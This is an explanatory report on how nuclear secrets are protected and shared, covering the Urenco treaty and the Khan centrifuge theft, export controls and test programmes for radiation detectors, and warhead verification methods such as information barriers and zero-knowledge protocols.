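In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands decided to combine their separate work on centrifuges. They signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo that led to the creation of the company Urenco. The treaty text, the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), commits the three governments to keep the technology from helping any country without nuclear weapons to acquire them. It also bars the joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium for explosives.

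A Joint Committee supervises the work and decides questions about classification. Each government has one vote and every decision must be unanimous, so any of the three can block an export, a licence or a transfer of information to another country. In the United States, a single department can declassify enrichment information that it owns.

The treaty's second annex sets the rules on secrecy. Each country appoints an agency to apply a common classification policy. It protects the shared secrets as it protects its own, subject to agreed minimum standards. The annex matches the countries' secrecy markings, so a British document marked Confidential becomes *VS-Vertraulich* in Germany. The receiving country can't lower the marking without the consent of the country that produced the document. Visitors to restricted areas need security clearance from their own country and written accreditation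 in advance.

Under the annex, if somebody loses or leaks a secret, the country where it happened must inform its partners without delay. That country alone investigates and decides whether to prosecute, although the others may submit evidence and have a right to learn the outcome. Each partner therefore depends on the others' honesty and competence.

A government that leaves the treaty must still follow its secrecy rules until the partners agree on a replacement. France later joined the collaboration on centrifuge technology through a separate treaty, which took effect in July 2006. The UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007) reproduces that treaty.

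### The Khan theft

Abdul Qadeer Khan had studied metallurgy in Europe, and in 1972 he took a job with FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that was a subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. He spent about three years there, including a short period as a translator at the Almelo plant, and went back to Pakistan in 1975. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, gave the British government's account of the case in a Commons debate (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 18 December 1979 vol 976 cc554-71*, 1979). He said only that Khan might well have had access to confidential information.

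Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, told Dutch investigators that in 1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. According to *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, on the Dutch history site Kernenergie in Nederland, officials had reported by July 1979 that Khan had obtained parts of a very advanced centrifuge technology, but the version of their report for parliament left this out. The government sent parliament that version in 1980 and released the original in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

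Khan also took the names of firms that supplied Almelo, according to the German peace research institute PRIF. Tam Dalyell, the Labour MP who had called the Commons debate, thought this commercial knowledge might have been the most important part of the theft, because Pakistan's small industrial base couldn't make many of the parts. Pakistan later built its enrichment programme with the stolen technology and helped Iran build one, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

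#### What the case exposed

The written rules already forbade much of what happened. Lamont told the Commons that people from outside the three countries could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement. Nobody had asked the committee about Khan or told it when he left for Pakistan, and it learned of the apparent breach only long afterwards. Dalyell said that people in the Netherlands had known for four years, and Lamont admitted that the Dutch had given no satisfactory explanation for the delay.

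The committee concluded that its rules were adequate in principle and decided to monitor them more closely. That was a reasonable but limited response, because even better rules on visitors would not have helped if a subcontractor's employee could get in without anyone applying them. The committee also asked Urenco to review security, which annoyed the three governments' specialists. According to *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an archive's summary of a German official's letter, they thought the committee should have asked them how the partner countries handled classification. Their objection was reasonable, since a company is badly placed to judge the governments that supervise it.

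Export controls also had a gap. Dalyell asked about a company in Swansea that had allegedly bought inverters, electrical devices that can drive centrifuges, and sent them to Pakistan. Lamont would not discuss the company, but said it was legal to export general-purpose goods that needed no licence. Britain began to control certain inverters in November 1978 and persuaded some other suppliers to do the same. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not agree a common list of such dual-use goods until 1992.

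The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but that the verdict was later overturned. By then he was out of reach of the Dutch police, and Pakistan would not have handed him over.

The Dutch may also have had a political reason for letting Khan go. In 2005 Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to hold Khan so that it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. This is one politician's recollection after thirty years. If it is accurate, at least some Dutch officials understood the danger while their treaty partners knew nothing of it.

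### The IAEA's advice on sensitive information

No treaty gives the IAEA power over what countries classify, but it publishes advice. Its *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015, Nuclear Security Series No. 23-G) is a non-binding implementing guide that suggests how governments might meet their responsibilities. Governments can write the guide's recommendations into their own laws.

The IAEA's *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information* deals mainly with theft and sabotage at civil sites, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group focuses mainly on countries seeking weapons. The IAEA guide defines sensitive information as information whose disclosure, alteration, destruction or loss could compromise nuclear security. Examples listed in an unofficial copy include guard arrangements, transport details, stocks of material, computer systems and "sensitive technology".

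The guide recommends that each country set up a national classification system and give its nuclear operators guidance on applying it. Its model system has three levels, Secret, Confidential and Restricted, and omits Top Secret because civil nuclear information very rarely needs it. The guide also recommends that people see only what they need for their work, after background checks suited to the classification level. It advises organisations to handle all requests for sensitive information through one office, because a common trick is to ask several departments separately and collect different answers.

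The guide warns against classifying too much as well as too little. Excessive secrecy costs money, conflicts with openness and makes the markings less meaningful to staff. Classifying information that is already public may be impractical, and restoring secrecy after wide disclosure may be impossible. The guide also says a country should consider treating harmless facts as sensitive if they reveal something sensitive in combination. This resembles the American rule on compilation, and neither has a formula for deciding when that happens.

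The IAEA is preparing a replacement, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), which pays more attention to information outside documents, including what people reveal in casual conversation. According to *NST070*, from the German technical organisation GRS, the draft is at one of the last steps before publication.

In the conference paper *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, the nuclear security specialist Mike StJohn-Green and a co-author defend the draft. They argue that the 2015 guide treats information too much like a physical object that is safe as long as it stays locked up. An adversary may not need a document if artificial intelligence can reconstruct its contents from scattered public facts. The paper is a little unfair to the old guide, which mentioned combinations of facts, but only in a brief note in an annex. The draft goes further by asking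 organisations to consider a higher classification for collections of information. This would help an operator decide what to release in future, but it would not remove facts already public.

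## Which radiation detection research is open, and which is restricted?

A radiation detector registers the gamma rays and neutrons that nuclear material gives off. An instrument that sorts gamma rays by energy can tell plutonium from the technetium in a hospital patient. Neutrons identify isotopes less clearly, but few ordinary goods emit them, so a neutron signal is suspicious in itself. The simplest detectors only count radiation, which causes problems at borders, where officers have to distinguish smuggled material from legal cargo. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, lists tiles, fertiliser, granite and sand as examples of such cargo in *Nuclear Security* (2025). Inspectors can also X-ray a container, because uranium and plutonium are dense enough to stand out in the image.

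Most knowledge about detectors is open, but governments restrict it more the closer it comes to describing equipment in use. Anyone can read how a detector crystal works. Shipping a finished instrument abroad may require an export licence, and people have usually had to be vetted to see how a named model performed in an American government test. The alarm setting at a particular port is kept secret from anyone who does not need it.

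### Physics and materials

Universities and companies publish most of their work on new detector materials, and much of what government laboratories do is public too. Medalia (2009), in *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*, a public report for Congress, described nine American technologies then in development. One was a new scintillator, a material that flashes when radiation strikes it. Another was GADRAS, a program from Sandia National Laboratories that identifies the materials in a container from the energies of the gamma rays coming from it. A third was an imaging system that uses muons, particles that come down from the upper atmosphere. For each, Medalia gave the physical principle, the funding, the schedule and the technical risks.

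A shortage of helium-3 has driven much of the recent research. This rare form of helium was for decades the preferred filling for neutron detectors, and border agencies bought many of them after 2001. The Department of Energy's *HRP Job Aid*, a training guide to recognising controlled detectors, puts demand at about 65 cubic metres a year and supply at about 20. Researchers at Northwestern University and Argonne National Laboratory responded by building a pocket-sized prototype based on a new semiconductor that contains lithium. Kansas State University also developed lithium-based detectors, and a company grew out of that work. Such research normally falls within the fundamental research exclusion, so the laboratories could publish their results and share them with foreign students.

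### Instruments on export lists

The Commerce Department does control most finished detectors. Its control list has an entry for each type, with one or more legal reasons for the control. The table shows the main entries.

| Item | Entry | Main reason for control |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld detectors for police and emergency crews | 1A004 | National security |
| Instruments specially designed to detect or measure special nuclear material | 2A291 | Nuclear non-proliferation |
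| Devices containing helium-3 | 1C232 | Nuclear non-proliferation |
| Devices containing enriched lithium-6 | 1C233 | Nuclear non-proliferation |
| Detectors hardened against nuclear effects and usable in missiles | 6A102 | Missile technology |
| Geiger counters, survey meters and most other instruments | 1A999 | Anti-terrorism, with a licence needed for North Korea |
| Cables, connectors and similar accessories | EAR99 | None, and usually no licence |

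Helium-3 and lithium-6 are on the list because a reactor can turn either of them into tritium, a form of hydrogen that some nuclear weapons use. The controls on border detectors that contain these materials therefore have little to do with smuggling. The helium rule applies to each tube separately and exempts devices with less than a gram. It is based on how much a tube can hold, even if the maker has put in less. The lithium rule exempts thermoluminescent dosimeters, the small badges that record a worker's radiation dose.

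How detection instruments are controlled depends a good deal on the words "specially designed". The Department of Energy groups a drive-through portal monitor, a pair of pillars that scans passing lorries, with equipment designed for special nuclear material. It puts a handheld identifier that police and nuclear inspectors use against trafficking in the same broad category as Geiger counters. An exporter therefore can't safely guess the category from how customers use the product.

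The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rather than the Commerce Department, licenses instruments made for the nuclear industry, such as monitors that measure enrichment in the pipes of a running plant and neutron monitors for reactors. It does so because these instruments help run the plants, and a country building its own plant would need them.

As with reactors, export controls also cover unpublished know-how, so a company that sells a lithium detector needs to check the rules before sending confidential production drawings to a foreign partner.

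### Public performance standards

After the attacks of September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) needed to know which commercial detectors worked, but no suitable standards existed. DHS asked NIST to help develop them. The result was the ANSI N42 series, named after the American National Standards Institute and published by IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The series has separate standards for the small alarms that officers wear, survey meters, handheld identifiers, portal monitors and vehicle-mounted systems. Each sets performance requirements and test methods.

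Radiation detectors from different makers used to record their readings in different formats. IEEE's *American National Standard Data Format for Radiation Detectors Used for Homeland Security* (2020) sets a common format, so an expert far from the scene can open any officer's file and check what the instrument found.

These documents are unclassified and free. DHS paid IEEE to let the public download seven of them, although standards bodies normally sell their work. IEEE (2016) replaced the 2006 standard for officers' personal alarms, and IEEE amended the new version in 2022. NIST also offers the test protocols and the spreadsheets that laboratories fill in. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Case Study*, the first standards took a year less than usual to finish, and the standards made buyers, sellers and users more confident that instruments met requirements.

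A smuggler can also read the standards, but a standard describes the minimum that a class of instruments should achieve. It does not disclose which model a port owns, by how much that model exceeds the minimum or how the staff have set it up.

### GRaDER

The Graduated Rad/Nuc Detector Evaluation and Reporting programme, or GRaDER, shows how DHS treated standards and test results differently. It belonged to the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which DHS set up in 2005. In 2005 and 2006, DHS had commercial detectors tested against the N42 standards, and none met all the requirements, according to its *DNDO GRaDER Guidance for Vendors*. Congress then required testing by law.

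Under GRaDER, a manufacturer could pay an accredited laboratory to test a product and send the report to the office, which assigned one of four levels:

- Level 0: no usable results, or results below the minimum.
- Level 1: the product met a chosen subset of the N42 requirements, mostly on radiation detection itself.
- Level 2: it met the N42 standard in full.
- Level 3: it also met a government standard based on actual threats.

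Taking part was voluntary, but DHS intended to reserve federal money for equipment that met its criteria. Purdy and Hautala-Bateman (2010) reported in *Graduated Rad/Nuc Detector Evaluation and Reporting (GRaDERSM) Program Testing Update* that no manufacturer had yet taken part. The office therefore made a one-time offer to pay half the cost.

That offer brought in 16 models: seven handheld identifiers, seven personal detectors and two backpacks. In *Graduated Rad/Nuc Detector Evaluation and Reporting (GRaDER®) Program Testing Update*, Hautala-Bateman (2012) told a standards workshop that none had reached even Level 1, though some came close. The result was less bad than it sounds. Every manufacturer had failed the documentation requirements, which she called an easy fix. Laboratories had also interpreted the same test methods differently, and many requirements had no clear pass or fail.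 Her briefing stated that at least one instrument could meet each requirement, but also that no commercial product could yet meet some of them, and these statements are hard to reconcile. The tests had exposed faults in the standards as well as in the detectors, and the office sent its proposed corrections to the standards committees.

#### What went public and what did not

In its 2009 guidance, DHS planned to put a list of successful products on its public website, where any police force could consult it before buying. A manufacturer could keep its product off the list, and DHS would then treat the results as the manufacturer's property. The earlier guidance for vendors stated more plainly that no one outside the federal government would see the results without the manufacturer's agreement.

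By 2010 the office planned instead to share the list through a FEMA database for emergency services and the Homeland Security Information Network, a government site with restricted access. DHS's *Introduction to the GRaDER Program Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) Site* describes the purpose as moving detailed information off the public website, "leaving only basic guidance in the public domain". Applicants for access had to supply a photo identity document and references from a supervisor, a federal sponsor and a personal acquaintance. Even approved users could not see everything, because the office kept each manufacturer's confidential information from its competitors.

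The remaining public pages gave little detail. DHS's *DNDO Agency Guidance on the GRaDER Program* (2015) consists of the programme's mission and objectives. DHS's *GRaDER Program Equipment Categories* (2016) matches seven types of instrument to their N42 standards and points to a list of accepted laboratories. Anyone could therefore find out how the office tested portal monitors, but only vetted users could see which ones did well.

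The restrictions seem to have been meant mainly to protect commercial information rather than to keep it from smugglers. DHS did call some of the material sensitive, but its explanation of the restricted site deals mostly with trade secrets and personal details. The office withheld the results for named products but made the overall result public. Hautala-Bateman told an open workshop that no instrument had passed, which might have been useful to a smuggler.

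A parallel project with the European Commission, ITRAP+10, had tighter rules from the start. It tested instruments against American and international standards in laboratories on both sides of the Atlantic. The governments paid for the tests, owned the results, and planned to restrict the joint report to the Commission and DHS. Each manufacturer would get a separate report on its own products.

### Who does this work in 2026

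DHS merged the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office into the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Congress broke up that office in the funding act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 30 April 2026, and several parts of DHS now share the work.

Research on detection has gone to the department's Science and Technology Directorate, with $21 million for developing detection capability. Customs and Border Protection buys and runs the portal monitors and other large systems, for which it received $36 million. The headquarters policy office is now responsible for the "detection architecture", the overall plan for what the country needs to detect and where. FEMA now handles training and a programme that equips large cities. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* also directs the Secretary to appoint a senior official to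 coordinate this work, and to explain to Congress how the department will avoid losing any of the old office's functions.

None of the transferred items carries the GRaDER name. NIST still develops standards, calibrates instruments and checks that they function, even though the office that did most to build on this public work is gone.

This arrangement may not last either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposed moving most of the planning, research and testing into a new office within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The law also still provides for the abolished office under an assistant secretary. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thinks that giving portal monitors to the customs service makes sense, but that a mere coordinator will have much less influence in the department,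 and that Congress should rewrite the statute. The closure could also make information harder to find, since a buyer in a small police force once had a single office to ask about test results and now has to work out which part of DHS holds them.

### What stays closed

Agencies restrict information about detection systems in use, including the alarm settings at a given checkpoint, where and when mobile teams search, and the weaknesses that exercises have revealed. Some of this information is classified. Much of the rest is unclassified, but officials may share it only with people who need it.

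A station that sets its alarms to go off at the slightest rise in radiation will stop many lorries full of tiles, while one that sets them higher to keep traffic moving is more likely to miss smuggled material. Textbooks describe this trade-off, and the Medalia report explains the standard graph that engineers use to compare the options. The setting a particular station has chosen is secret, because a smuggler could use it to estimate the odds of being caught there.

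Medalia's report also contains the best argument for the difference. Steady improvement in detectors makes smugglers less certain of success, which deters some whom the equipment would not catch. Governments gain from that effect by publicizing that detectors are improving while keeping the exact performance of each one secret. The effect depends on smugglers hearing about the improvements. A government whose detectors are not improving could deter smugglers equally well by claiming that they are, as long as the claim is not exposed.

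### Publication review of university projects

Security agencies fund a lot of university research on detectors. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office ran an academic programme with the National Science Foundation from 2007. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for weapons, funds groups of universities that study detection and train students for the national laboratories.

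Federal funding does not by itself make research results secret. Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, the government controls federally funded fundamental research by classifying it when national security requires control. Unclassified work is free of restrictions except those set by law. An agency that gives a university an ordinary research grant therefore usually asks only for an acknowledgement and a copy of the paper.

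Contracts vary more, and whether a project counts as fundamental research depends on what the sponsor may do with a draft. Under Commerce's rules, the work keeps that status if the sponsor may only comment on the draft, check that it does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, or delay it briefly to file a patent. If the sponsor can forbid publication of the findings themselves, the project loses the fundamental research exclusion until the restriction ends. Researchers who voluntarily submit a paper to the government keep the exclusion for whatever the reviewers agree to release.

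Many universities refuse contracts that require a sponsor's approval to publish, partly because doctoral students have to publish a thesis. But a paper that a student writes with a co-author at a national laboratory may still need review, because laboratory staff must get their employer's approval before they release technical work. The reviewers look for classified facts, export-controlled details and other people's trade secrets. They normally approve the paper, perhaps some weeks later and with a sentence changed.

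Review tends to restrict publication when research uses borrowed data. Suppose a student invents a better method for spotting uranium in noisy measurements and tests it on recordings from real portal monitors that an agency has lent the university. The recordings might reveal how the agency has set up its equipment or what normally passes through a port, so the student may have to publish the method without them. That makes the claim harder for others to check. Measurements of actual warheads are far more sensitive.

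### Public datasets

One solution is to use synthetic data, as the Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories did in a public competition in 2019 on Topcoder, a website for programming contests. Competitors had to write software that finds a hidden radioactive source using readings from a detector driven down a city street. This is hard because the background radiation keeps changing as the vehicle passes brick, granite and asphalt, which give off different amounts.

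The organisers simulated the data, so they did not need to release recordings from a real search. They built a computer model of a street, based loosely on Knoxville, Tennessee, and used the Monte Carlo method to simulate what a common type of detector would register along it. Each run lists the time and energy of every detected gamma ray. About half of the 9,700 training runs contain no source. The others contain weapons-grade uranium, weapons-grade plutonium, a medical or industrial isotope, or uranium combined with a medical isotope. Competitors had to decide whether each run contained a source and, if so, identify it and state when the detector came closest to it.

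The laboratories checked that the simulation was realistic by comparing their method with measurements at a National Guard training site in Pennsylvania. They later published the data for anyone to use, along with a description of how they made it. Researchers around the world, including people who would never pass a background check, can now compare their software on the same problems.

The dataset contains no alarm settings, patrol routes or records from equipment in service. It also lacks much of what makes real searches difficult, such as faulty instruments, traffic and tired operators. Agencies still have to test any algorithm that does well on the dataset against real measurements, but they can do that in private. This is probably the best available compromise between openness and secrecy, since outsiders can develop new algorithms while the sensitive facts remain secret.

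### How much should be open?

The case for openness is clear for physics, materials and standards. Companies can't build to a standard they haven't seen, and customs services in poorer countries can use the N42 documents without paying for their own research. Smugglers gain little, because they can't learn from general physics what awaits them at a given border. The case for restricting alarm settings is just as clear, because publishing them would help smugglers immediately and outside researchers can do useful work without them.

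It is hard to decide whether to publish test results for named products. A police chief who spends public money on detectors ought to know which ones failed, and manufacturers have more reason to improve when buyers can compare products. But purchasing records often show which agency owns which model, so a public list of poor performers could point to poorly protected places. DHS's compromise of giving access only to vetted people addresses that risk fairly well. Its weak point was the manufacturer's veto, which was not needed for security and let a company hide a bad result from the local agencies most likely to buy the product.

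Secrecy also makes it easier for testers to run flawed tests. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office's tests of a new and expensive kind of portal monitor. It found that the office had done trial runs with almost all the materials planned for the formal tests, and had let the contractors adjust their machines in between. DHS defended the tests, but eventually gave up its plan to install the monitors widely. To discover the problem, the auditors needed access, technical knowledge and independence from the office that wanted the machines to succeed, but they did not need the test data to be public.

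## What happens when a detector would reveal a weapon secret?

An arms inspector may learn design secrets by pointing a radiation detector at a nuclear warhead, even if it is the same kind of detector that customs officers use. The gamma rays that reach the detector depend on which isotopes the warhead contains, how much of each there is and what material lies between them and the detector. A good spectrum, which records the radiation sorted by energy, therefore holds clues to the design. In the United States, such design information is Restricted Data. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids states with nuclear weapons to help others acquire them. Governments fear that a rival who learned how their warheads work would find weaknesses.

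Arms control treaties have mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead of warheads. Under the START treaty, the United States cut the wings off B-52 bombers and kept the remains in the open in Arizona so that Russia could check them, according to MIT News' *How to dismantle a nuclear bomb*. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 and never covered tactical weapons or warheads in storage. A treaty that covered them would need inspectors to confirm that an object headed for dismantlement is a warhead and not a dummy. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another.

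### The Black Sea experiment

In the late 1980s, a dispute over long-range cruise missiles launched from ships was holding up the START talks. The Soviet government wanted to limit the missiles and believed inspectors could check the limits. The American government, which was ahead in these missiles, said verification was impossible. The U.S. Navy also did not want Soviet inspectors aboard its ships and refused to say which ones carried warheads. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to run experiments on verification, but nothing happened, as Cochran (2011) recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment*.

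Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked with Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, to test whether detectors could show if a ship carried nuclear weapons. On 5 July 1989 American and Soviet scientists measured the radiation from the warhead of a cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. Cochran brought four other physicists, and Velikhov assembled more than two dozen Soviet scientists. Three American congressmen, several reporters and many KGB officers also attended.

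The scientists ran seven experiments. The American detector, on the missile launcher, identified the isotopes in the warhead, and neutron detectors in Soviet helicopters detected it from farther away. Two of the other Soviet instruments did not detect it. Both teams concluded that inspectors could find a warhead in its normal place on a ship, but that a navy could hide one.

Gorbachev had ordered access to the warhead over the strong objections of Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapon design laboratory. The evening before the experiment, the Americans learned that they could record for only ten minutes. A KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit, but Cochran and a colleague, Steve Fetter, slipped in set-up and calibration periods and left with about 24 minutes of data.

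The Americans published their spectrum, which Cochran says is still the only unclassified gamma-ray spectrum of a nuclear warhead. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues (1990) reported that it revealed no sensitive design information. The Russian weapon laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California compared the published data with a library of American warhead designs and worked out which kind of design fitted best. Cochran heard that they had reached a conclusion about the type of weapon, which he considered interesting but harmless to Soviet security.

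Both sides had a point. A physicist who starts from nothing probably can't derive a design from a few minutes of data, but one who already knows many designs needs much less data. The Americans had only highly simplified models to compare with their measurements, so they couldn't easily judge what a weapon designer would learn from the measurements.

### Information barriers

An information barrier lets an instrument make a full measurement of a secret object but shows the inspector only a yes or no. The electronics sit in a sealed enclosure, a processor inside analyses the data, and a green or red light gives the result. Designers have used two kinds of test. The attribute approach checks a short list of agreed properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium and whether there is more than an agreed amount. The template approach checks whether the object's radiation matches that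 of a reference warhead.

American laboratories began with templates. Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed a template system in 1988, according to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. The Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its weapons, has used one since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in their containers. A later version from Sandia National Laboratories reduces the whole spectrum to 16 numbers, which can still be used to identify the component, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020).

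But a stored template is itself a secret, and the two countries could not agree on how to protect it. In the 1990s they also needed a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons that Russia planned to store at its Mayak site. Most of the work therefore moved to attributes.

#### The Trilateral Initiative

Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this problem together from 1996 to 2002. Thomas Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project, described its progress in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). The partners considered every measurement method they could think of and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They agreed that inspectors would learn only whether each result was above or below an unclassified reference value. A watchdog circuit would disable the system if anyone opened it.

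In *The Trilateral Initiative*, a later account, Shea explains that the partners chose to accept plutonium and highly enriched uranium in secret forms without trying to establish that the objects were warheads or parts of warheads. This made verification manageable, but it omitted the check a disarmament treaty would most need.

American scientists demonstrated an attribute system to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000. By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model treaty. But the Bush and Putin administrations cared less about the project than their predecessors had, and in 2002 the partners declared it a success and closed it. Russian engineers later finished their own system with American help and showed it to a joint audience at Sarov in 2009, but by then there was no agreement under which anyone could use it.

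#### Two parties who distrust the same box

Attribute tests are easier to agree on than template tests but also easier to cheat. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have fixed the thresholds, the host knows exactly what an object needs to pass. A list of properties detailed enough to exclude every dummy might itself reveal the design.

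With either approach, both sides have to trust the device. The host must be sure it has no hidden channel that leaks the measurements, and the inspector must be sure it has no hidden function that turns the light green for a fake. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the equipment had to come from the country where inspectors would use it, and the agency's normal ways of checking its instruments did not work under the secrecy rules. Shea called this the agency's most challenging task. Modern electronics make the task harder, because a chip has millions of components too small for an X-ray to show.

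### Proving a match without measuring the secret

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a system in which the secret data never exist in a form anybody could steal. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Their first paper on it, from 2012, explains the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to convince Bob of this without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same secret number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. The buckets in each pair match, so he can be fairly confident that those in the tenth do too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If Bob counts equal totals, the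 bags held equal numbers. He still doesn't know how many, because he never learned how many marbles were already in those buckets.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) replaces the buckets with neutron detectors. Out of the inspector's sight, the host sends a beam of neutrons through a warhead to make an image much like an X-ray, then preloads a set of detectors with the negative of that image. When the inspector later places those detectors behind a genuine warhead and switches on the beam, the image and its negative add up to an even count everywhere, the same count the beam would produce with nothing in the way. A dummy that differs from the warhead leaves a visible pattern.

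A dishonest host could make a dummy pass by preloading detectors with the dummy's negative. The inspector therefore decides at random which detectors go with the reference warhead and which with the other objects. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculated in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that, with ten objects and a one-in-ten chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, a cheating host passes a single round at most 19% of the time. Further rounds reduce that figure. A host that cheats also loses its secrecy, because a mismatched image contains real information.

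Philippe and colleagues then built a small version. A pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a black hood stood in for the warhead. The detectors were tubes of gel in which neutrons produce bubbles, so they had no electronics to tamper with. An identical pattern gave a flat result, as the theory predicted. The team caught three of four fakes beyond reasonable doubt. In the fourth, they had replaced a single steel cube with an aluminium one, and the difference was weak enough that chance alone would produce it about once in 77 tries. They suggested repeating the test in such cases.

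#### Encryption by foil

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a different method, in which the host places a foil of secret composition behind the warhead and the inspector measures only the radiation that comes from the foil. The inspector can't calculate what is in the warhead without knowing what is in the foil, but can tell whether two objects give the same result. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) tested this with plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic, and distinguished them with high confidence from copies that contained lead.

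The MIT method responds to particular isotopes, which the original Princeton design did not do well, but it gives up some secrecy because the inspector sees a scrambled spectrum instead of a blank. R. Scott Kemp, one of its inventors, called it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. That was too strong, because the test shows only that two objects match. When the MIT group tried a related method with neutrons in 2019, Karl van Bibber, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, observed that it detected the wrong isotopes more easily than the wrong shape.

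To catch a dummy with the wrong shape, the inspector has to measure from several angles, and each extra measurement reveals a little more about the object. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, showed in simulations that many measurements could be enough to reconstruct simple symmetrical objects. They left the foil out of the simulation, so reconstruction would be harder for a real inspector, and Vavrek and colleagues had already suggested using a new foil for each angle. Still, the two sides would have to negotiate the number of measurements as carefully as the equipment.

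### Work in 2025 and 2026

Kowitt and colleagues, from MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tried to build an information barrier that both sides could inspect. It has no chips or software that could hide extra functions, only about 500 ordinary electrical parts large enough to X-ray or test one by one. The raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The circuit discards everything outside two agreed time windows, and the inspector reads two counts from a row of lights. In the test it distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium, with a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in a billion. This result comes only from the two days when the neutron source was steady.

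Kowitt and colleagues also describe a way to limit sabotage. The inspectors supply several copies of the device, and the host takes all but two apart to look for tampering. If two of ten copies were doctored, the chance that the host would happen to leave exactly those two intact is 1 in 45. But somebody could still tamper with the detector, the cables or the parts before delivery, and they leave those problems to later work. They have not yet tested the device on plutonium or on dummies of the wrong shape.

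Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy want to verify warheads without a reference warhead. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that templates can leak information and that each works for only one warhead design. They trained a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise a genuine warhead under a zero-knowledge procedure. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) lists training and testing the system on sensitive data, including real warhead specifications, among the main hurdles. The system also has the same problem as the sealed box, because an inspector would have to trust a network whose reasoning is hard to check and which the other side may have trained.

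*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes how a state could prove that its list of warheads complies with a treaty without revealing the list. The state would publish an encrypted commitment to the list, update it several times a day, and attach a mathematical proof of compliance that other governments could check. Inspectors would still have to check whether the list is accurate.

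### The reference warhead

All the matching methods except the Chinese proposal depend on one object that everybody accepts as genuine. If that reference object is a dummy, identical dummies will pass every test. The usual proposal is for inspectors to arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Someone then has to guard that warhead, or the record of it, for as long as the treaty lasts. Vavrek and colleagues regard this as an open question that outsiders can't fully answer, because it requires classified knowledge of how a country moves and stores its weapons.

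### Open methods and secret data

Apart from the Black Sea measurements, the published experiments described here did not need a warhead. Philippe and colleagues used metal cubes, and Kowitt and colleagues used uranium plates and put their circuit design online. Britain and Norway built an information barrier using a mock bomb called Odin, in which two common radioactive sources stood in for plutonium. Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them, but its engineers could work on the whole device. A weapons laboratory can test a published method on real components in private, as Sandia did at Pantex.

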